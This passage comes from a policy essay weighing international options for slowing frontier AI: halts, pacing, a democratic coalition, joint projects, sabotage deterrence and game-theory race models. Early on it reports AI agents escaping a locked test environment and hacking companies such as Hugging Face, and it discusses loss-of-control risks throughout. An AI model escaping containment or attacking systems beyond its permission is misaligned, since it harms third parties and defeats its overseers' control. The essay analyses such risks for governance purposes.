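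The draft may also be going out of date. It limits training because it assumes that no existing model is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, governments will also have to control how people use it, which requires more invasive monitoring. In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Epoch's index showed no such acceleration up to the start of that month. But if Amodei is right, a cap on training would still let companies run thousands of copies of models that can look for better algorithms.

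### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

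A week after that disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed it within a day or so. Their single request, reprinted in The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, was for Washington to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to deliberately slow automated AI development.

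The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter's reasoning is that no single company or country can do it alone. Each company might prefer that all of them slowed down, but a company that slows by itself loses customers and staff to the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which was easier because it left the method open.

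Amodei proposed a method in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps that need progressively more participants, though he does not insist on taking them in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. A company can do this alone, and Anthropic committed to it at once.
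2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, since competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. For now this means American companies, because no other democracy has a frontier developer.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

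Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend it on alignment, but he would not give up the American lead to get it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he wants to keep in place against China, including restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and protections against model theft and distillation.

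On 30 November Amodei outlined a law for the American part of the plan. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Under his proposal, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block a model that passed certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. He did not specify the thresholds. Anthropic meanwhile postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as an experiment and not a permanent commitment.

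Amodei's limits on ability have an advantage over MIRI's limits on compute, because they do not loosen as algorithms improve. But a regulator can measure a model's ability only after a company has done at least some of the training, and nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, which is why Scher and colleagues favour conservative compute limits. A drafter's choice between the two therefore depends largely on whether it is acceptable to find out that a model is dangerous only after building it.

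The waiting period also suggests roughly how long the United States could pace alone. If each wait delayed the next American model by its full length, and Chinese developers kept their speed, three or four waits would use up a seven-month lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American researchers could keep working with older models. Chinese developers might also slow down because the American models they learn from would be less capable, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out. The paper, by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later.

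Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, takes the opposite view. He said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes him, observes that Chinese cooperation might or might not change his answer.

Other critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company does have something to gain from rules that make it harder to overtake. Amodei's November proposal partly answers Karpf, because it would make the rules compulsory and let government agencies block a model. It does not satisfy the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the industry's best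 practices are still far too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), safety experts argue that the proposed law would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

### A coalition that stays ahead of China

Amodei's plans for pacing grew out of a proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that was mostly about winning. He called for an "entente" of democracies that would gain a clear lead, even if only for a while, by securing their chip supply, scaling up quickly and denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The members would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share its benefits with any country that supported them. As more countries accepted this deal, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by taking it too than by competing.

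Amodei has since changed his mind about speed, but he still wants democracies to stay ahead. In January 2026, according to Semafor's summary, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, returned to the coalition. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, the United States and its allies would coordinate how they manage AI risks, share critical parts of the supply chain and tighten export controls. In September he asked the same companies and governments to slow down, as long as China did not overtake them.

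The coalition limits its rivals' access to chips, and limits its own members' AI development only if they choose to add pacing. It needs the United States and the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment, which are Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. If any of them kept selling to China, that would weaken the controls. A country that only hosts data centres could also weaken them by renting those centres to China. The coalition can form even if China refuses, because its members expect it to.

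Anthropic makes the best case for this approach in a paper on what the world might look like in 2028. The coalition's members already have a substantial lead in compute, so their main task is to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Unlike a halt, the plan doesn't require trusting Beijing or having inspectors in China, and it can begin with controls that already exist.

The weakness of a coalition of democracies is that a loss of control could start inside it or in a country it has shut out. A commentary from the Toda Peace Institute argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes cannot be confined to one group of democracies, and calls for the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification. Under its proposal, a body with members from outside any one coalition would have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would be fairer to countries without a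 frontier developer, but would probably take much longer to set up than Amodei's timetable allows.

The coalition may also provoke the race it is trying to win. The Decoder describes the June essay as applying Cold War logic by proposing an alliance that excludes autocracies. A government that learns that its rivals are planning for military superiority has good reason to speed up its own work or interfere with theirs.

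### A joint project

States could instead build AGI together, so that none of them gets it first. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a strict version in 2023, a multinational consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other projects at home. Without this ban, a joint laboratory would be just one more competitor, as the European Future AI Initiative would be if it tried to build AGI.

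The model for a "CERN for AI" is the laboratory that 12 European states founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. An AGI project could copy CERN's shared budget but hardly its openness, since anyone who obtained the project's model could use it. It would also be hard to persuade the United States to accept equal voting, because it would contribute most of the technology and could be outvoted on any decision.

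In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested a different model based on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries founded it in 1964, and voting power followed investment. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but it needed some partners to agree to important decisions. An American-led AGI project could offer allies a share of the profits and some influence while the United States kept the largest say.

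The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. China joined Intelsat in 1977. Two satellite networks could operate side by side without much danger, but two AGI projects would be racing each other. A joint project meant to end the race therefore needs both the United States and China, while one meant to spread the benefits among allies can start without China.

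Members of a joint project would have to share their best methods and decide in advance who could use the finished system, and for what. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up frontier development or work for the project. Even a project that included every state could lose control of what it built. Scher and colleagues reject an immediate joint project because nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align such a system, but they would allow something like it at the end of their proposed halt. A joint project might therefore work better as a way to end a halt than as a replacement for one.

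### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can restrain each other without a formal agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that no major power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it, and that each could stop its rivals by sabotage. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

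It would work in escalating steps. A government first spies on its rival's AI projects. If one of them seems close to giving the rival a decisive advantage, the government secretly disrupts the training. If that fails, it can openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the site. Because the rival knows this, it has less to gain from seeking such an advantage. The three authors think major powers are already in roughly this position. They recommend making the situation more stable by stating clearly what would trigger an attack, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

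MAIM has a great advantage over a treaty because it does not depend on either side keeping a promise. It also needs as few as two states, provided they can find and damage each other's projects. A country such as South Korea, which might be unwilling to attack a Chinese or American data centre, would have little influence over either country.

But the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires it to attack first, based on a guess about how close a rival's project is to success. AI improves gradually and companies hide their best work, so a government could easily act too early or too late. Defenders of MAIM can answer that frontier projects employ thousands of people, which gives spies many ways in. Spying would give a government some warning, but it still might not be able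 to tell an ordinary new model from a dangerous one.

Sabotage might also fail. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, so it might delay the project by only a few months. A defender of MAIM could reply that the threat only has to make a bid for dominance unattractive, not impossible, and that an attacker could strike again. Yet states can weaken the threat by hiding and hardening their facilities, which come first in Karl Mueller's list of strategies for preventing attacks on AGI projects, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Each state that does this successfully becomes harder to deter. Mueller also points out that a victim might not know who carried out a covert attack. Secrecy helps the saboteur avoid retaliation, but it makes it harder to show other states what will happen if they try the same thing.

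MIRI's treaty relies on a similar threat but limits how members could act on it. They could use force only in an emergency or after trying everything else. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the damage to others and end the attack once the target stopped. The Executive Council would then review whether the attack had been necessary. Those rules, together with the inspections, should make mistaken attacks less likely than under MAIM, but they require an agreement between states, and MAIM was designed to work without one.

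Deterrence does little to prevent accidents. A government would sabotage a project it noticed and feared, but a careless developer could lose control of a system that no rival had thought worth attacking.

### Warnings and limits on military use

Incident warnings require much less of governments. Suppose agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face broke into China's power grid during an American test. Chinese officials might think the American government had attacked them, and a quick warning would give them a reason to wait before retaliating. It would not prove the attack was an accident, so such warnings would work better if officials had already exchanged some technical information.

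The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. The Center for American Progress had recommended one before the talks, along with a regular working group on pacing and a joint definition of a "genuine security threat", so that arguments about trade would not crowd out arguments about safety. It also proposed that both countries publish their alignment and control research. It argued that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies could use the American research to make their models safer. The think tank IFP proposes that the two governments use their talks to write guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare methods of verification.

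The other narrow measure is to keep people in charge of major military decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to AsiaOne. A government that doesn't want to hand its weapons to a machine gives up little by making such a promise. The promise is also hard to check, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds is still formally in control.

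In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to make rules about military AI easier to enforce. The cartel would set standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since members could sell to governments and non-members might lose access to valuable markets. The cartel would need the big military powers, because they have the most to hide, but it would not need every state.

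Any two states can set up a warning channel, and it works almost as well if others refuse to join. A promise about nuclear decisions is more valuable if every nuclear power makes it, including Russia. None of these measures slows the development of AGI, but they could prepare governments for stricter measures. MIRI's own route to a halt begins with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels and advance notice of major training runs, and only then by negotiations on limits.

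### The six options compared

In the table, a member is required if the arrangement would fail without it.

| Option | Required members | What they give up | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (MIRI's draft) | United States and China, with cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands; eventually every state that could build AGI | Large training runs, some AI research, secrecy and the benefits of better models | Secret projects, advances made with existing models, and how to restrain a founder that leaves |
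| Pacing | One company for embedded evaluators; all American frontier companies for domestic limits; China for a long slowdown | Some speed, and some secrecy towards evaluators | Where to set the limits, and what to do if safety work does not catch up |
| US-led coalition | United States and the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment | Sales to China, and some national control over supply chains | Loss of control inside or outside the coalition, and China's reaction |
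| Joint project | United States and China if it is to end the race; United States and allies if it is to share benefits | Separate frontier projects, technical secrets and sole control of the result | How to build AGI safely, and who decides how to use it |
| Deterrence by sabotage | At least two states able to find and damage each other's projects | The security of their own data centres | Mistaken attacks, hidden projects and accidents that no rival foresees |
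| Narrow measures | Any two states for warnings; all nuclear powers for full coverage of nuclear decisions | Some secrecy about incidents, and the option of automating certain decisions | The race itself, and the development of more dangerous models |

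## Deciding whether China has to be included

American companies could slow down for a few months without China's agreement, but a slowdown of several years would probably need it, because Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. Many people who accept this still oppose a deal because they either expect Beijing to cheat or would rather run the risks of a race than help the Chinese government win it.

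### The case for including China

The practical argument for including China is that American companies can't delay for long on their own without losing their lead. If they stop while a Chinese developer seven months behind keeps going at its usual speed, the developer catches up in seven months. If they slow to half speed instead, it catches up in about 14 months, but they have still delayed their own progress by only seven. Scher and colleagues want far longer than that for alignment research, so they need China to stop too.

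Supporters of pacing without China can reply that Chinese developers would also slow down once they had nobody to copy, and that tighter chip controls might slow them further. But nobody has tested this, and if it is wrong, the United States would find out by losing its lead.

Loss of control would harm both the United States and China, whichever one it began in. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post in 2025 therefore called for Trump and Xi to sign a conditional treaty, which would limit development only when models came close to causing global threats. A network of AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would judge when that had happened. The two governments would not have to agree on when AGI will arrive. However, if the treaty restricted only the models that had reached that point, American companies, whose models are better, would have to stop about seven months before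 Chinese ones. The limits would therefore have to apply to everyone at once.

A sceptic can also answer that the two governments may not both believe in the danger, even if both countries face it. A government that doubts the danger has little reason to stop, and it would benefit if a more worried rival did.

Exclusion could also lead to sabotage or war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to beat China to AGI, arguing that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. In a response, *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) thinks the prospect of such an advantage is a reason to cooperate, because China and Russia would probably attack first if they expected the United States to dominate them forever. Brakel was director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against an AI race.

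James Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons suggests, less alarmingly, that Beijing would have no need to risk a war to stop an AGI that could not neutralise China's nuclear deterrent. But such an AGI would not give the United States the dominance that Aschenbrenner expects, which would weaken his case for racing. If AGI would let one country rule the others, it is hard to believe that those countries would wait quietly while it was built.

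### The case against

The most common objection to an agreement with China is that China would cheat. A state that signed and secretly carried on could overtake a rival that had really stopped. How likely inspectors are to catch a cheat is largely a technical question, but the American lead would give them some time. Suppose both countries stop with the United States seven months ahead. A secret Chinese project working at full speed would need seven months to catch up, and one working at half speed to stay hidden would need 14. The lead would therefore be a useful safety margin in a joint pause, even though it is too short for the United States to pause for long without China.

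Other opponents object to the character of the Chinese state. Amodei called it autocratic and a "high-tech surveillance state" in January 2026, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Aschenbrenner wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". Anthropic argues that whoever leads in AI can shape the rules for it, so democracies have to lead.

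*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* replies that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic and does not make a country a threat to others. It points out that Amodei himself thinks the Chinese people would suffer most from their government's use of AI. This reply is incomplete, because a government that faces no free press or elections can also hide a broken promise more easily. Still, a treaty with a bad government can be worth signing. In 1963 the United States agreed with the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, without changing its opinion of Soviet communism. China's authoritarianism is a good reason not to let Beijing win a race, but a much weaker reason to refuse a deal that would end it.

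Some oppose slowing down because they fear giving away a lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump refuses to slow down for this reason. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. The think tank said a unilateral American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to build superintelligence.

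That is an argument against stopping alone. If both countries stopped, the United States would stay ahead, and Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to push Beijing towards a mutual deal. If they are right that Beijing would refuse to stay second, the United States may have to give up some of its lead or offer another concession, such as relaxing chip controls.

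Beijing might also negotiate only to gain time. When a user called DMMF asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether China would build AGI if the West stopped, one respondent who had spent almost a decade in China dismissed the country's talk of safety as sour grapes. The respondent argued that China was nowhere near building anything significant, so it gave up nothing by promising restraint. That suspicion was reasonable when Chinese developers were far behind, but in late 2026 they were months behind and would give up a real chance of catching up if they promised to stop.

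Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued on the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China's concern about AI risk is real, but that China will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Washington can protect itself without deciding whether the concern is real. Talks gain time for China only if American companies slow down or the government relaxes its chip controls before there is a deal, and the United States does not have to do either.

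### A two-player example

The following game, with illustrative numbers, shows why two governments might race even if both would prefer to stop. The United States and China each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. But whether one country races or both do, there is a probability *r* of catastrophe, in which case both get 0.

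| Situation | Average payoff | If *r* is 10% | If *r* is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Racing alone | 4(1 − *r*) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Both race | 2(1 − *r*) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Being left behind | 1 − *r* | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An outcome is stable if neither side can do better by changing its own choice. Mutual restraint is stable only if 3 is at least 4(1 − *r*), so *r* has to be at least 25%. Below 25%, the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with less than 3.

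Mutual racing is always stable, because 2(1 − *r*) is never less than 1 − *r*. If the other country is racing, holding back does not prevent the catastrophe, and it ensures that the other country wins if no catastrophe occurs.

When *r* is above 25%, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on how much the governments trust each other. A government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least (1 − *r*)/(3*r*). The more dangerous both governments think the race is, the less trust they need. The required chance is 78% when *r* is 30%, 50% when *r* is 40%, and 14% when *r* is 70%.

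The two governments may estimate *r* differently, though. Suppose Washington thinks it is 40% and Beijing thinks it is 10%. Beijing will race, because by its own estimate racing alone is worth 3.6 and holding back together only 3. If Washington realises this, it will race too, because racing is then worth 1.2 to it and holding back only 0.6. Both would have preferred to hold back together, but the government that worries less decides the result. The same is true if Washington is the one that worries less.

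Washington could get the same bad result by misjudging Beijing. If both governments privately put the risk at 40% but each thought the other put it at 10%, they would both race. Telling each other how worried they were would not be enough, because a government that planned to race would also want its rival to think it was worried. A government would be more convincing if it gave something up, for example by stopping one of its own training runs.

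If Washington puts *r* at 40% and Beijing puts it at 10%, an agreement could still work if sanctions or a high chance of getting caught early made racing alone at least 0.6 points less attractive to Beijing. Washington could also try to convince Beijing that the danger is real by sharing evidence from accidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Raising Beijing's estimate from 10% to 25% would make mutual restraint stable without any penalty, although each side would still have to trust the other.

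### "Racing to the Precipice"

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

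A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* is the level of enmity between teams, from 0, where a team does not care which team builds the safe AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The benefit and the cost balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*) therefore mean fewer precautions.

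The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to an example where μ is 2, so differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| Number of teams | What each team knows | Risk of disaster with full enmity (*e* = 1) | Risk with half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Only its own | 33% | 19% |
| 2 | Everybody's | 42% | 23% |
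| 5 | Nobody's capability | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | Only its own | 67% | 44% |
| 5 | Everybody's | 67% | 45% |

Additional competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but they lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ, the relative importance of capability, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In this case, only teams that know they are weak take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger group.

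Surprisingly, teams in this model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival knows how small its lead is and cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

That version is probably the closest to the situation in late 2026, because both countries can tell fairly well from benchmarks who is ahead. In it, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. Amodei's plan to use America's lead to slow down relies on much the same logic. But halving the enmity would increase the leader's safety level as much as doubling its lead. If the United States widened its lead with export controls that made relations with China much worse, it might gain no safety.

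Unlike these teams, real governments can sign agreements, punish each other and learn from small accidents before a large one. Armstrong and colleagues treat agreements as a way to escape the race they describe, and also recommend building trust and merging projects. Their model is most useful for showing how developers behave if nobody does any of this.

### How large a lead would be enough

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing among democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states, chiefly China. This is right if China keeps its usual speed. But he also hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, and the US lead is only about seven months. Without China in the agreement, gaining that much time would require Chinese developers to slow down anyway or the United States to get much further ahead first. He hopes for the second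 and wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, replied that this gives Washington a reason to put off slowing down forever. If a larger lead is always better, no lead is ever large enough. In her view the obstacle is psychological, because people who fear losing to China find new reasons to think that it is about to win. She calls these reasons the "but China" bundle and takes apart several of them:

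- **Talent.** Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much.
- **Electricity.** Industry uses almost two thirds of China's supply, and no amount of electricity can replace missing chips.
- **Data.** Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese companies rarely share what they collect. Both countries' developers train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

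Qian argues that people also confuse competition at the frontier with other contests, such as whose models are downloaded most or how quickly factories adopt AI. China could do well in those without getting any closer to AGI. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a slowdown at the frontier would mean losing everywhere. The argument is less convincing if adoption earns Chinese companies the money and experience they need to build better models later.

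The evidence from Washington supports Qian, since Trump said in September that the United States was ahead and still refused to slow down. Amodei is a weaker example, because Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks without waiting for a larger lead. Mistaken claims about Chinese talent or electricity also don't prove that nobody could ever be satisfied with the size of the lead. A government could show that Qian was wrong about it by setting a threshold in advance, for instance by promising to pace American companies whenever China's average lag over the past year was more than six months.

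Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a different gap in Amodei's argument. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the United States would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He also sees no reason to assume that the US government would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

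America's lead over China may be better measured in compute than in months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much compute. If the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that companies spend on it, while they continue to sell and use their existing models.

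More compute also speeds up research, though much less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. A company that used up its lead on safety work could therefore regain it later. He adds that accidents also cause delays, since OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release in 2026. Working at a steadier pace might not have slowed it much.

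Parrack has a good answer to people who think losing a seven-month lead means losing everything. But the margin he relies on would shrink if Beijing made Chinese companies pool their chips while American companies stayed separate, or if the export controls failed. He also admits that the United States has no real lead if China can copy its models overnight by stealing weights or through distillation. His argument works best for a slowdown of about a year in which the United States uses some of the time to secure its laboratories. Over a decade, China could make enough of its own chips to greatly reduce the American compute advantage.

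### Whether each country would stop by itself

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the United States and China would each hold back from AGI out of self-interest, not because of a treaty, as the debate assumes. He argues that an AGI nobody could control would take power from both the American government and the Chinese Communist Party. Once both countries had forbidden their own companies to build it, they would have a shared reason to stop everyone else. China's inclusion would then come naturally, because the hardest decision, to ban AGI at home, would already have been made.

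He says no such decision has been made because the leaders do not yet understand the danger. He blames misinformation from people who claim that we will learn to control AGI in time, and compares it to the campaigns that once defended tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol.

A leader who fully accepts Tegmark's premise is certain that building AGI would destroy his own government, so he would not build it even if he couldn't confirm that a rival had stopped. The objection that each government would stop only with such confirmation therefore doesn't apply to him. Leaders who are less certain face a harder choice, and the two-player example can show roughly when it arises.

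In the original example, mutual racing was always stable because a country that stopped alone did nothing to reduce the risk. If each racer instead adds its own separate risk *r*, both countries survive a two-sided race with probability (1 − *r*)². Stopping alone then makes everyone safer, and it is the better choice if 1 − *r* is more than 2(1 − *r*)², that is, if *r* is above 50%. If a catastrophe counts as −10 instead of 0, the threshold drops to about 8%. Tegmark's argument can therefore hold even if catastrophe is not certain, provided that a country's own restraint lowers the risk substantially and its leaders think a catastrophe is much worse than losing the race.

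*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* rejects the first of those conditions. It treats AGI as a prize whose value changes over time, and examines how valuable it has to be before a player stops waiting and seizes it. In a nuclear standoff, the threshold for attacking rises with the expected damage from retaliation. In an AGI race, a player that waits suffers just as much from the leader's accident as the leader does, so the damage affects both choices equally and cancels out. The severity of the accident therefore doesn't change the point at which players race. They may race even when they expect to lose by it, which the paper calls the "Suicide Region".

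*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race (2026)* proposes to fix this by making developers pay for the danger they create and spending the money on safety research. The payments would discourage racing, and the research would make it less deadly. But participation would be voluntary, and it is hard to see why a government afraid of being overtaken would join.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful about self-interest. In their model, two governments each choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does, as Tegmark predicts. If they fear it somewhat less, they both pause only if they trust each other. The leader may also pause while the follower races to overtake it. Or both may race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Pausing becomes more attractive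 when winning matters less, and when the governments are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, uses a model of a race between a leader and a follower, and says Amodei's plan fits the case in which the leader pauses and the follower does not. The newspaper argues that in this model the follower stops when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, rather than when it has fewer chips. That is probably too strong, since a follower with no realistic chance of winning also has less to gain from racing. But if Amodei took the model seriously, he would pay more attention to China's fears. By the newspaper's count, his essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

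The New Indian Express also criticises the way American leaders talk. Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". In the model, the two countries have the least room to pause when the prize is that large.

Two of the seven people who wrote the Roussel paper work at the Future of Life Institute, so they have a cause to promote, and the paper has not yet passed peer review. The paper argues that fear of losing control is growing, and much of its evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls. In one poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. American public opinion might eventually influence Congress, but it is not evidence of what Xi Jinping believes.

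### Whether a faster race would be safer

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps starts her case for a faster race from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms itself for defence frightens its neighbours into arming too. Uncertainty makes this worse, because a state that can't tell whether a new weapon is defensive will assume it isn't. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while knowing little about each other's plans. AI is even harder to judge from outside because other states can't count algorithms as they can missiles.

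Kreps therefore thinks that shortening the uncertain period before AGI could be safer than prolonging it. Once built, AGI might help prevent wars. A government could use it to predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and to notice where its own strategy might lead to escalation. Kreps suggests that governments and companies build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them, so that rivals simulating the same crisis might get similar warnings. She does not expect a single AGI under the United Nations.

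She makes two important assumptions: that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, and that rivals can see enough of each other's benchmark results and training runs to follow their progress. On that timeline, a two-year slowdown would lengthen the uncertain period by only 7% to 13%, which is a small drawback if it makes accidents less likely. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period is nearly over, and there is much less to gain by hurrying.

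Brundage also shows that speed has already hurt safety. Companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testers often had only a few days or weeks with a new one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Kreps addresses a narrower worry, that AI systems will occasionally give wrong advice in a crisis, and proposes shared procedures for handling such errors. These procedures would not help much against a system working against its operators.

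Her case for openness concerns the danger of war, since a government that knows nothing about its rival might attack out of fear. *Racing to the Precipice* argues that more information increases a different danger, because a developer that knows its rival is close behind might skip safety tests. If the United States and China showed each other more but agreed on no limits, they might lower the risk of war but raise the risk of an accident. Openness would be safer with limits on training, which would leave a developer that saw a close rival less freedom to speed up.

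Kreps admits that Beijing might refuse to be open, because secrecy could help it deceive an opponent in a crisis. She suggests starting with steps that reveal little, such as tracking compute and energy use. She also concedes that a country could end up worse off if it opened up and its rival did not.

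## Judging whether Beijing and Washington would sign

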